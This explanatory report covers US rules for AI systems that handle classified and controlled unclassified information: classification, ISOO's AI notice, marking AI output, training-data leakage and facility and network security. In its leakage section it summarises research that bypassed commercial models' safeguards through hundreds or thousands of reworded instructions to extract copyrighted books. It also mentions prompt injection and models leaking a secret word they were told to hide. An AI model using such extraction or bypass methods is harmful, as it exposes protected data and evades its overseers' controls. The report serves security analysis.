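# Security standards for AI systems that process classified or controlled unclassified information

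## What counts as controlled information, and who sets the rules for it

Controlled information consists of classified information and controlled unclassified information (CUI), and the United States government restricts access to both. Classified information could damage national security if disclosed, and officials mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. CUI does not meet that threshold, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy still requires agencies to protect it. Engineering drawings for military equipment, health records and payroll records can all be CUI. Only people with permission may handle controlled information, and only in suitable places and on approved computer systems.

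An AI system that reads controlled information comes under the same rules as any other computer system that does. Most of those rules are older than the technology. The two highest-level rules are presidential orders from 2009 and 2010, which deal with people who read documents and machines that store, copy or transmit them.

### Classified information

*Executive Order* 13526, a written direction to the executive branch that President Obama signed in December 2009, sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with "original classification authority" must make the decision. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must fall under one of eight headings, which include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, and weapons of mass destruction. Finally, the official must reasonably expect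 disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe that damage. Another of the eight headings covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that bear on national security, so an official could classify a weakness in a military AI model.

The level depends on how severe the damage would be: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave" damage. The order has no sample documents, and officials must predict the harm, so two of them could classify the same page differently. As a rough illustration, a report on how many of a battalion's vehicles are awaiting repair might be Confidential, the plan for the battalion's next operation might be Secret, and the name of the informant on the enemy's staff who described the defenses might be Top Secret. When an official has significant doubt, the order favors the lower level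 or no classification.

Someone who copies, extracts or summarizes classified material must carry the source's markings over to the new document, a process called derivative classification, but does not need original classification authority. The order also allows an official to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that meets the test and that no single fact reveals. Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, and has its own labels.

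A Top Secret clearance does not give a person access to all Top Secret information. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is classified information divided into compartments, and a person needs a separate formal briefing for each one, according to the Defense Department training course *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security*. One category of SCI the government publicly acknowledges is Special Intelligence (SI), which covers intelligence from intercepted communications. A report based on an intercepted call might be marked TOP SECRET//SI, and an analyst with a Top Secret clearance but no SI briefing would not be allowed to read it.

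### Controlled unclassified information

Before 2010, agencies made up their own labels for material that was sensitive but not classified. UC Santa Cruz's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, a page from the university's technology office, reports more than 100 different markings. Executive Order 13556, published in the Federal Register as *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), describes the result as a "confusing patchwork". Agencies marked and protected documents inconsistently, often kept the policies behind the labels out of public view, and hindered lawful sharing. The order replaced the labels with one program and put the National Archives in charge of it.

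The regulation under that order is *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), Title 32, Part 2002 of the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR Part 2002). It defines CUI by two tests. First, the government, or someone acting on its behalf, must have created the information or hold it. Second, a law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or specifically permit agencies to control it. An agency head's general discretion to keep things private does not satisfy the second test.

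CUI does not include information that a company keeps on its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor was made for one. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If a company trains a model for itself, using its own data, the weights are not CUI, however valuable they are. A model that the company trains for an agency under contract could be CUI if a CUI category covers it.

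The National Archives publishes those categories in the CUI Registry, an online list open to anyone. Agencies may use only the categories on the list, and each entry gives a description, a marking and the legal authority behind it. The registry also shows whether an authority makes the information CUI Basic or CUI Specified:

- **CUI Basic** is information whose governing law calls for protection without setting out how. Agencies then apply one uniform set of safeguards. The National Archives' *CUI Category* entry for Information Systems Vulnerability Information is an example: it covers information that could lead to harm to computer systems if left unprotected. A list of unpatched flaws in an agency's network would fit, and its banner reads simply CUI.
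- **CUI Specified** is information whose governing law sets out particular handling rules of its own. The National Archives' *CUI Category* entry for Controlled Technical Information covers technical information with a military or space application, and its banner reads CUI//SP-CTI. The authority is a Defense Department contract clause. Engineering drawings are the obvious case, but the entry also lists data sets, source code and executable code, so the training data and software for a military AI system could come under it.

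The rules for CUI Specified may be stricter than those for CUI Basic or just different, and the Basic safeguards apply to anything the Specified rules don't cover. As with classification, an official with significant doubt about whether something is CUI should leave it unmarked. The marking does not affect whether a disclosure law, such as the Freedom of Information Act, requires the agency to release the document.

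### Who writes the rules

Part 2002 carries out the executive order on CUI, and 32 CFR Part 2001, *Classified National Security Information* (2010), carries out the order on classified information. Both regulations come from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), whose directives on classification bind every agency. ISOO, which joined the National Archives in November 1995, issued Part 2001 in its present form in 2010 (ISOO, 2010). The Archives has also delegated its CUI duties to ISOO's director.

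ISOO's notices rank below the regulations, which they interpret, and can change much faster. Until recently the office issued one series for classified information and another for CUI. In June 2026 ISOO (2026) announced that it was merging them because both kinds of information have national security implications. The first notice in its 2026 list, issued in March, concerns the use of both kinds with AI (ISOO, 2026). In September, in Notice 2026-07, ISOO (2026) restated what every agency's CUI program must contain and listed the application of AI among the government functions that depend on sound CUI programs. These notices bind agencies, but they apply to a company only through a law, a regulation or the terms of a contract.

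ISOO's rules determine what needs protection, but most of the technical detail comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes the federal government's general computer security standards. One of these, SP 800-53, is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, which are individual safeguards such as logging every access to a file. Part 2002 makes several NIST documents binding by citing particular editions of them. For SP 800-53, it cites the April 2013 revision. NIST has since replaced that edition, but the regulation requires the Archives to publish a notice in the Federal Register before enforcing another one. The legal text can therefore be years behind the standard that security staff use.

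Three other bodies add rules within their own territory:

- **The Committee on National Security Systems** sets requirements for the government's most sensitive computers, with NIST's standards as the usual minimum under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). Its members represent the Defense Department, the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office and the National Security Agency.
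- **The Director of National Intelligence** has overall authority over SCI policy, and may also issue directives on how the intelligence agencies handle CUI.
- **The Defense Department** has its own CUI instruction and its own registry, in which the Defense Department's *Controlled Technical Information* entry mirrors the one at the National Archives. It also writes the security clauses in its suppliers' contracts, and checks compliance through a program called Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC.

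An AI project in a military intelligence office could answer to every body named so far. None of them has sole charge of AI, and each regulates it under its existing authority over a type of information, computer or contract.

### Three kinds of computer system

The same document can fall under different technical standards depending on whether it is on a national security system, another federal system, or a system that a contractor runs for its own purposes.

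The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Defends America's Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026) describes a national security system as one that handles classified information or supports military or intelligence missions. The binding definition is in a federal statute. In June 2026, Part 2002 still cited an older section of the U.S. Code and a 1990 presidential directive that NSPM-12 rescinded that month. Civilian agencies also own national security systems.

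Other federal systems are those that an agency uses or operates, or that a company operates on the agency's behalf. Under Part 2002, if an agency outsources information processing that it might otherwise do itself, the company's system counts as federal, even if the company owns the hardware and also uses it to serve private customers.

Everything else is a non-federal system, usually a contractor's own computers. A company that receives CUI drawings so it can build landing gear, for example, processes that information only as a by-product of manufacturing. Agencies may not treat its network as their own. For CUI Basic, they must instead use SP 800-171, NIST's shorter list of requirements for systems the government does not run, unless an agreement sets a higher level of protection.

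Under this distinction, the same AI model can be subject to different standards depending on whether it runs in a federal system. If a company hosts a chatbot for an agency's staff, who use it to summarize CUI, that is a federal system and SP 800-53 applies. The starting point is SP 800-171 if the landing gear manufacturer installs the same model on its own servers to summarize the same drawings, even though the model behaves identically.

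| Information | Whose system | Main governing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | An agency's, or one that a company runs for it | Committee on National Security Systems requirements, with NIST standards as the usual minimum |
| Classified | A contractor's own | 32 CFR Part 117, the rule for contractors that hold classified information |
| CUI | An agency's, or one that a company runs for it | SP 800-53, with confidentiality protection at the moderate level or above |
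| CUI | A contractor's own | SP 800-171, unless the law behind a CUI Specified category sets its own safeguards |

An agency may also keep CUI on a system it has approved for classified information, since those stronger safeguards are sufficient under Part 2002.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Federal security standards protect three properties of information. Confidentiality means only authorized people can see it. Integrity means nobody has improperly altered or destroyed it, and it is genuine. Availability means authorized people can access it reliably and in time to use it. NIST's standard FIPS 199 has agencies rate the harm from losing each property as low, moderate or high, and the ratings determine how many controls a system needs.

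The rules for controlled information focus heavily on confidentiality. The three classification levels are based only on the harm that disclosure could cause. Part 2002 sets a minimum confidentiality impact level of moderate for CUI Basic but no equivalent minimum for integrity or availability, and it prescribes SP 800-171 specifically to protect confidentiality. That emphasis suits a filing system, where the main risk is a leak. With an AI system, integrity matters at least as much, because a model that misstates a source or works from a document an adversary has altered can do damage without disclosing anything.

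### Training, retrieval and agents

A language model learns by predicting each next word or word fragment in a very large body of writing. Developers adjust its weights slightly after each error, over trillions of fragments. They then train it on example answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions to make it a usable assistant. The weights do not store the training documents as files, so no one can look one up or delete it as they would in a database, but the model can sometimes reproduce passages from them word for word.

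Most organizations that want a model to work with their own documents use retrieval instead of retraining the model. When a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages in a document store and adds them to the model's input with the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. The model's weights do not change. The documents stay in the store, where the organization can still restrict, correct or remove them, though copies of the retrieved passages may also remain in conversation histories and logs.

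A chatbot produces text and waits for a person to act on it. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as search, email or a program that runs code, with little or no human input between steps. After each step, the software feeds the result back to the model, which chooses the next step. A chatbot with retrieval that is asked to prepare a briefing drafts it from passages supplied by a search program. An agent given the same task might search four databases, open the files it judged relevant, write the briefing and email it to a distribution list. The agent would then have made several decisions about controlled information, including which files to open and who should receive the briefing. The rules are written on the assumption that a person makes these decisions.

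## Putting controlled information into an AI system, and marking what comes out

ISOO (2026) published its guidance on AI in one short notice, Notice 2026-01, on March 30. The notice is about the "responsible use" of classified information and CUI with AI, and in early December it was still the only one on ISOO's list with AI in its title. The first five of its ten numbered paragraphs cover the background and ISOO's legal authority.

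### What the notice requires

In paragraph 6, ISOO says agencies must follow every requirement in the two executive orders and their regulations, Parts 2001 and 2002, when they handle controlled information on an AI system or make a risk decision about one. ISOO highlights the sections on safeguarding, access and dissemination. The marking rules also apply, though ISOO doesn't mention them specifically.

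The notice's only prohibition, in paragraph 7, bars agency personnel from entering classified information or CUI into an AI system that is internet-enabled, connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or connected to an environment that lacks the right accreditation. An employee who pastes a CUI spreadsheet into a public chatbot breaks this rule even if the chatbot's operator promises to delete the data. The paragraph covers only agency personnel, so the terms of the contract would govern a contractor's employee who did the same.

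Read literally, the clause on CUI bars input to systems connected to environments that "meet the standards for protection of CUI". This is probably a drafting slip, since ISOO must have meant the reverse. A more serious problem is that ISOO defines neither "Internet-enabled" nor "control". Under the Defense Department's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), a commercial cloud service may hold the department's CUI if it has an authorization from FedRAMP, the government-wide program that assesses cloud services, and meets extra Defense Department controls. Because a company owns and runs that infrastructure, a strict reading of paragraph 7 would bar staff from entering CUI into a model hosted there. A looser reading would allow it, because the agency controls the service through its contract and its own approval. The looser reading fits Part 2002 better,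 since that regulation treats a system that a company runs on an agency's behalf as federal, but ISOO leaves agencies to work this out.

In paragraph 8, ISOO "advises" agencies to involve the chief information officer, the chief information security officer, the CUI program manager, the classification management staff and the information technology staff in the decision. Agencies "should" also update their classification and CUI policies to cover AI. Neither verb creates a duty. A chief information officer who approved a chatbot for CUI without consulting the others would go against ISOO's advice but would not break a rule in the notice. ISOO's September notice on CUI programs ends with a statement that it binds agency actions, but Notice 2026-01 has no such statement and takes its force from the orders and regulations it restates.

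### Open, closed and asymmetric systems

In paragraph 9, ISOO sorts AI systems into three types to help those officials discuss them:

- **Open systems** take in new information and adapt to it, and they may answer similar questions differently over time. ISOO's examples include chatbots that learn from their users.
- **Closed systems** do not change unless a developer or administrator changes them. ISOO calls them deterministic, with output that is "consistent for identical inputs", and gives pre-trained models without updates as an example.
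- **Asymmetric systems** take in outside information but do not use or pass on what the user enters beyond the session or a boundary that the administrator sets.

A language model with fixed weights does not fit the description of a closed system. For each position in its answer, the model gives every possible next token (a word or word fragment) a probability, and separate software then picks one. If the software always picks the most likely token, the answer is the same every time, at least in theory. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, a common setting for chatbots, the answers vary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*). If the most likely token has a 99% probability at each of 100 steps, the chance of randomly drawing exactly that sequence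 is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

A single test of a "closed" model can miss a leak. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in training data and then tried to extract them. When one of their models always picked the most likely token, it never reproduced a value that had appeared only once or twice in training. With ten random draws per value, it reproduced about 0.2% of these values in a few of the test runs.

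ISOO's types also bundle together properties that vary independently, so common systems fall between them:

| System | What fits the "closed" type | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model on a separate network, answers drawn at random | Nothing changes after deployment | Answers to the same question vary |
| Fixed model that searches an agency document store | The weights stay the same | New documents change the answers |
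| Fixed model with a memory of past conversations | The weights stay the same | Answers adapt to the user |
| AI agent with an email tool | The weights may stay the same | It sends information beyond the session |

The asymmetric type suits the document store fairly well, though outside material can carry prompt injection, which is text written so that a model treats it as an instruction. The asymmetric type does not suit the agent, because the agent may have to pass information on to do its job.

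ISOO attaches no rule to any of the three types, so assigning a system to the wrong type has no direct legal effect. The prohibition in paragraph 7 depends on a system's connections and accreditation. It would bar CUI from a closed model on a public website but allow it on an open, constantly learning model inside an accredited network. But an official could take "closed" to mean "predictable" and approve a system after too little testing.

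Autonomy gets even less attention. ISOO's general definition of an AI system, which comes from NIST, mentions "varying levels of autonomy", but no rule in the notice depends on the level. Suppose an agent on a Secret network emails a summary to a list that includes someone with no need to see it. Paragraph 7 does not apply, because nobody entered anything into an unapproved system, but the safeguarding regulations still forbid the disclosure. Agencies lack guidance on which actions an agent may take alone and which a person must approve first.

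### Prompts, logs and memory

Most input mistakes involve putting information on a system approved only for less sensitive material, which the Defense Department's security course calls spillage. Chatbots make this mistake easier because they are useful for the documents staff handle all day. After the Defense Department launched its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, some staff complained of too little guidance on data security. In February 2026, DefenseScoop reported that military bomb-disposal technicians, whose work depends on classified technical data, had been warned to use only approved government systems.

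If an analyst types a Secret paragraph into an approved system, the text may also end up in the conversation history, system logs, a temporary cache and backups. Each copy is as classified as the original. Notice 2026-01 does not mention logs or memory, so agencies have to apply the general rules to them. ISOO's September notice helps a little with CUI, which it says agencies must mark in every format, including metadata. A chat transcript's metadata would therefore need a marking as well as the transcript.

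Agencies have good reasons both to delete these copies and to keep them. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes secure systems for intelligence work that often erase questions and answers when a session ends, so that nothing remains to leak or to train a later model. But *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (Federal News Network, 2026) recommends recording who asked what and which model ran, and investigators would want that record after a leak. A log that includes the text of each question keeps what the erasure was meant to remove. An agency could log document numbers instead of passages, or keep full logs at the system's highest level and let very few people read them.

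Memory that lasts between sessions can also carry classified details into unclassified work. Suppose an assistant saves notes about a user's work on Monday, when the user is reading Secret reports, and uses those notes on Thursday for an unclassified press briefing. The user may not notice that a detail came from Monday's reports, and the source document, with its marking, is not on the screen.

Logs can also become training data. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organizations to protect user feedback to the same standard as training data if they feed it back into a model.

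### Marking an AI-written summary

A person doing derivative classification carries markings over sentence by sentence. Suppose an analyst has three reports on a foreign port. Report A is Secret until 2045, though some of its paragraphs are unclassified. Report B is Confidential until 2036, and Report C is unclassified. The analyst writes a summary with one sentence from a Secret paragraph of A, one from B and one from C, and marks the sentences (S), (C) and (U). The page takes the highest level, SECRET, and the later declassification date, 2045. The analyst lists the classified sources and adds a name or identifier, because Executive Order 13526 requires derivative classifiers to identify themselves.

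Suppose an AI system writes the summary. If the search software keeps the marking of each passage it retrieves, it can find the highest level among them and mark the page with it. Marking each sentence is harder, because the model might combine a date from B with a Secret detail from A, or cite the wrong report. The analyst has to check each sentence against the sources, which uses up some of the time the system saved.

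A simpler approach is to mark all output at the level of the input, as NSA recommends "in general". The guidance is also meant for private companies and uses "classified" loosely, for any ranking by sensitivity, but an agency could adopt the same rule for classified information. The rule would usually be safe but would often mark output too high. If the summary drew only on C and the unclassified paragraphs of A, the page would be marked SECRET even though it contained nothing secret, and staff could not move it to an unclassified network without a review.

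The closest existing rule, in Part 2001, covers pages that a system assembles on request from a database. If the system cannot determine the right marking for a page, the page takes the highest classification level in the database and carries a warning. Nobody may use that page as a source for derivative classification. If this rule applied to AI, an analyst could read a summary marked this way but could not copy its markings into a report. The analyst would have to use the original documents or a classification guide, in which officials list what is classified and at what level.

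Executive Order 13526 assigns derivative classification to "persons", who must take training at least every two years. ISOO's notice on that training dates from 2011. Software may suggest markings, and a Pentagon pilot automates part of the work, but the order was written on the assumption that a trained person applies them.

Some agencies may want an unclassified document written from classified sources. Telling the model to leave out the classified information is a weak safeguard. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked them for a story. A second model then had to decide which of two stories went with the word. The models steered away from the word they were hiding, and the second model could detect the avoidance. Within two model families, larger models leaked more. The leakage disappeared in short texts such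 as jokes. Hiding one word in a story is very different from keeping secrets out of an intelligence report, but the result favors keeping classified passages out of the model's input.

### When harmless items add up to a secret

Marking output at the level of the input fails in the dangerous direction when unclassified facts together reveal something classified. Consider three unclassified records:

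- A fuel contract shows that a small coastal airfield will receive three times its normal delivery in the second week of March.
- A travel voucher shows 12 members of a Navy unit going to the nearest town that week.
- A training schedule shows that the same unit spent the winter practicing how to clear sea mines.

Together they suggest where and when the Navy will clear a minefield, a military plan that an official could reasonably classify as Secret. Classification by compilation is an old problem, but until recently the person who read fuel contracts rarely read training schedules as well. An AI system with access to all three could connect them in seconds, perhaps in answer to a vague question about activity on the coast.

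The source markings don't show whether the combination is classified, because all three sources are unclassified. If a classification guide covers the combination, the analyst can apply the guide. Otherwise, someone with original classification authority has to decide. No guide could list every combination in advance, because 1,000 documents contain about 166 million groups of three.

Compilation also exposes a gap in paragraph 7, which restricts what staff enter. In the Navy example, the staff entered only unclassified information, so they could lawfully have used a system approved for nothing higher. The summary might still be Secret, and it would already be in that system's logs.

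The Defense Department's guide comes closer to addressing this. The department recommends that system owners compare an AI system's outputs with the types of information the system was approved to handle, at least at every reauthorization, and move the system to a different impact level if the two no longer match. It also advises teams to include classification authorities in discussions about the risks of combining data. But reauthorizations can be years apart, and a model can connect three records at any time in between.

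### How much training data comes back out

Until recently, government models could read classified documents but were not trained on them. In March 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Defense Department planned to have AI companies train models on classified data. The training would take place in data centers accredited for classified work, and the department would keep ownership of the data, according to text quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The Decoder reported that the department would first test the approach on unclassified data.

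How likely a model is to reveal secrets from its training data depends heavily on how often they appeared there. Noor and colleagues trained four small models, with about 1 to 2 billion weights each, further on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers. Each planted value appeared between 1 and 50 times. The researchers then acted as an attacker who could query the model and had the text just before a value but not the value itself. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 16.4% of the values that had appeared 5 times, 64.4% of those that had appeared 10 times and 94.7% of those that had appeared 20 times. Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none of the values that had appeared 10 times and 61.7% of those that had appeared 50 times. Information is also repeated in intelligence files, where the name of an important source, one of the facts most in need of protection, could appear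 in dozens of reports.

A training method called differential privacy stopped the leaks in this experiment. It limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to each change. With it, the attacks recovered none of the planted values in 9,600 attempts. But it also reduced Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from about 79% to 47% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

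Larger models generally leak more of their training data. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) tested the Pythia models, whose training data is public, on 500 documents that each contained a real email address or phone number. Maricato gave each model the text before the address or number, drew 32 continuations, and counted a leak only if the model produced that exact address or number there and not after unrelated text. The leak rate rose from 5.6% for a model with 410 million weights to 16.6% for one with 6.9 billion. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) also found that larger models reproduced more personal data.

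Commercial safeguards reduce the problem but don't remove it. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract copyrighted books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening of a book and kept asking it to continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, after the researchers bypassed its safeguards by trying 258 variations of the instruction. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 variations and stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% with no bypass. These are extreme cases, since popular books are quoted all over the internet, and most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10%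 of training sequences.

Some apparent leaks of training data are only accurate predictions. Cooper and colleagues gave a model the start of Wikipedia passages it was trained on and checked whether it produced the next 10 tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of those passages and for 1.84% of similar passages written after its training, so about a quarter of the apparent leaks could have been prediction. The same study shows why a failed attack is little evidence that a model hasn't memorized a passage. In Llama 3.1 70B, some 50-token passages from books had a probability as low as 1 in 10^27 but could still be distinguished from comparable text outside the training data. Nobody could expect to generate such a passage by sampling, but someone who had the weights and already suspected a particular secret could measure its probability and might be able to confirm it.

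### Whether the weights are classified

Executive Order 13526 defines information without regard to its physical form, so if a user can get a Secret sentence out of a model, it is hard to argue that the model's weights do not contain Secret information. The harder case is a model that trained on Secret documents but has never reproduced one in testing. Most of its training data may be unrecoverable, and treating the weights as Secret would keep a useful model off cheaper and more accessible networks. The evidence still favors caution, because Noor and colleagues found that standard privacy scores were poor predictors of which planted values would leak. An agency therefore could not use those scores to certify that a particular secret is safe.

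ISOO does not mention weights in Notice 2026-01. In its guide, the Defense Department advises teams to document where their data came from, partly to help categorize the resulting system, but says the guide "does not delve into classification differences". The plainest statement is from the contractor Everforth ECS, which writes on its blog that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". That is the cautious reading of the order, but it is a company's opinion and is not binding.

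Under that reading, a model trained on Secret and Top Secret documents would be Top Secret. If the documents came from five SCI compartments, only people briefed on all five could use the model. Agencies would also have trouble loosening the restriction later, because no one can delete a single document from the weights. The reliable way to remove a document's influence is to retrain the model without it.

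The alternative is to ignore the compartments, but then people could learn things they have no clearance for. A former AI policy lead at Google and OpenAI warned in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* that this would be the main risk if the whole Defense Department shared one such model. In German's article, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares documents for AI systems gives the example of an Iraq analyst asking for the real names of agents in Asia. The former CIA analyst's company benefits if agencies keep secrets in a searchable library instead of training on them, but the argument still holds because agencies can control which users see each document in a library, while everyone who uses a model uses the same weights.

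Researchers are trying to give models similar limits. *No More, No Less* (2026) proposes software that decides how much of a model's internal capability a user may draw on for each request and blocks the rest without altering the weights. These limits hold only while the agency's own software runs the model, so anyone who copied the weights could run them without the limits.

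## Physical security: rooms, data centers and separated networks

Protecting a classified model from theft starts with securing the building that houses it. If the weights, document store or chat logs are classified Secret, the drives that hold them fall under the same federal rules on rooms and locks as a cabinet of Secret reports.

### Storing classified equipment

When no authorized person is watching classified material, an agency must lock it up. The *Safeguarding* subpart of Part 2001 of the Code of Federal Regulations allows a government-approved safe, a vault or an open storage area. In an open storage area, staff can leave classified material on desks and in running computers because the room protects it. The walls, floor and ceiling must be permanent and attached to one another, so that a break-in leaves visible damage. The entrance needs a solid door with a built-in combination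 lock, and large vents need bars, a grille or an alarm.

Paper and removable drives can be locked in a safe, but a cluster of AI servers has to keep running overnight, so in practice it needs a vault or an open storage area.

An open storage area for Secret material must also sit inside other layers of protection, such as a guarded compound. This is called security-in-depth. A cleared employee must inspect the room every four hours, or the room must have an alarm that someone responds to within 30 minutes. For Top Secret material, the room must have an alarm, and someone must respond within 15 minutes, or within five if there is no security-in-depth.

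Contractors follow the same storage standards under Part 117, the industrial security rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule's *Safeguarding classified information* section adds details about alarm companies, guards and record-keeping. It also requires contractors whose open storage areas have raised floors to have procedures to make sure nobody has tampered with the floors. This matters for data centers, which often run cables and cooling under raised floors. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees most contractors that hold classified information, approves open storage areas using a form described in its *Open Storage Approval Checklist*.

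Part 117 also requires contractors to give each Top Secret item a serial number and take an annual inventory, but it exempts electronic files on an authorized system from the numbering. Without that exemption, a contractor would struggle to run a chatbot with retrieval, because retrieval makes new copies of passages with every question.

### Facilities for compartmented intelligence

Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2010), allows staff to process, store, use or discuss SCI only in an accredited Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF). An AI system that reads even one SCI report must therefore run inside a SCIF, and the screen that shows its answer must also be in one.

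The construction details are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). The standard wall has three layers of gypsum board on studs, with sound-deadening fill, and runs from the true floor to the true ceiling. Walls around open storage without security-in-depth also need steel mesh or plywood. A SCIF has one main door, with a combination lock and an access control device, and every perimeter door has an alarm. Designers must keep openings for pipes, ducts and cables to a minimum.

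An accrediting official approves a SCIF's concept, security plan and final design before construction starts, then accredits the finished room. A different senior official decides whether to grant waivers. Accrediting officials need a waiver even to exceed the standard, because ODNI wants SCIFs to be uniform enough for agencies to share.

Some SCIFs contain smaller areas for particular compartments. In the least restrictive type, people may view and process compartmented information on approved workstations but may not store it, physically or "logically". If an AI assistant saved its chat history of such work on the workstation, that would arguably count as storage. The area would then have to meet the rules for the strictest type, where everyone with free access must have been briefed on every compartment inside.

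Computers and cables also give off faint radio signals, and metal pipes and power lines can carry signals out of a room. An adversary with a sensitive receiver might reconstruct some of what a machine is processing. TEMPEST is the government's name for studying and controlling this leakage. Part 2001 leaves each agency to decide on TEMPEST measures based on its judgment of the risk. For a SCIF, a certified specialist reviews the plans and may recommend foil-backed wallboard, treated windows or non-conducting sections in metal pipes.

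These rules may have become much stricter. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, says a 2025 overhaul of ICD 705 made radio shielding mandatory in walls, ceilings and doors. It predicts that many existing SCIFs will need a complete rebuild over the next four to five years. The directive on ODNI's website is still the 2010 text with technical amendments and contains no such requirement, so a project team should confirm the current standard with its accrediting official before starting design.

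### The lighter rules for CUI

Revision 2 of SP 800-171 lists six physical requirements: limit access to authorized people, protect and monitor the building, escort visitors, keep records of who enters, control keys and badges, and protect CUI at other work sites, including homes. SP 800-171 has no construction standard, so a contractor could meet these requirements with a server in a locked, monitored room of an ordinary office building.

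| | CUI on a contractor's system | Secret, open storage | SCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | No set construction | Permanent, and show signs of a break-in | Layered, sealed and soundproofed in the standard design |
| Entrance | Controlled keys, badges or locks | Built-in combination lock | One main door with combination lock and access control |
| Alarm response | No set time | 30 minutes, or inspections every four hours | 15 minutes, or five for open storage without security-in-depth |
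| Signal leakage | No requirement | Agency decides according to risk | Specialist reviews the plans |
| Approval of the room | None separate from the system's assessment | Agency, or DCSA for most contractors | Accrediting official |

Some officials demand more physical security than the rules require. The *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), written for the Defense Department by the nonprofit research organization MITRE, includes complaints from companies about having to do CUI-only work inside SCIFs. For an AI project, that demand could mean a multimillion-dollar construction project instead of a locked server room.

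### What accredited space costs

Official cost figures are scarce. The Army Corps of Engineers' archived *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) starts with the cost of an ordinary office building and adds factors for construction and security labor. The Federal Emergency Management Agency expected one SCIF in Virginia to cost $6 million to $8 million and take two years to build, according to a summary of its notice in SamSearch's *Buildout of SCIF* (2025).

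*Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), from the consultancy Plante Moran, puts large SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and small or complex ones often above $1,000. *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, from the trade magazine *Area Development*, gives a range of $350 to $1,000. At $500 per square foot, a 10,000-square-foot server hall would cost about $5 million, excluding computers.

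Delay may matter more than cost. Stolley and colleagues say accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months, and companies told MITRE of waits from several months to over a year. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, releases a new generation about once a year, so a room designed around one generation may open after the next is on sale.

Sharing existing rooms ought to help, but getting approval can be difficult. Part 2001 requires agencies to accept one another's approvals at the same security level unless the room has a waiver or other exception. Yet one company told MITRE that it had to build a new SCIF in a building that already had a suitable one, although the owner had agreed to share. Four companies reported waiting an average of 10 weeks for approval to share a SCIF, and the longest wait was 52 weeks. Most of the 105 organizations that gave MITRE evidence were companies that would gain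 from faster approvals, so its figures are more useful as accounts of contractors' experience than as averages.

### Separated networks

Locks and walls do little to prevent data spills onto unclassified systems, the most common kind of security violation by contractors. DCSA documented 815 violations by contractors in fiscal year 2025, of which 58.9% were data spills, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Industrial Security* (2026). Improper storage, physical loss and improper physical transfer together made up 23.4%, though that share might be higher if contractors had fewer locks and alarms.

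The government runs separate networks to keep classification levels apart. The Defense Department uses NIPRNet for unclassified work, SIPRNet for Secret and JWICS for Top Secret and SCI. People often call the classified networks air-gapped, meaning they have no direct connection to the internet. These networks can still span the world, because devices encrypt the traffic before it leaves an approved room. A model on SIPRNet cannot call a commercial service or download its own updates, but people at many bases could use it.

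Each connected site must protect its own equipment. A Defense Department checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2026), puts unguarded and unlocked SIPRNet equipment in the most serious category of finding. Contractors told MITRE that getting connected often takes two years, and that filters then block services they need. Some staff responded by carrying classified media between sites by hand, which adds a risk that the filters were supposed to reduce.

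### How data crosses between networks

A cross-domain solution moves data between networks at different security levels, or lets one person view several of those networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes the transfer as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in the data, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*.

When data moves from an unclassified network to a Secret one, the main danger is malicious software. The transfer system checks that each file's type matches its name, scans the file for malware and may rebuild it to remove anything hidden. Some designs include a data diode, a device that sends data in only one direction, so nothing leaks back.

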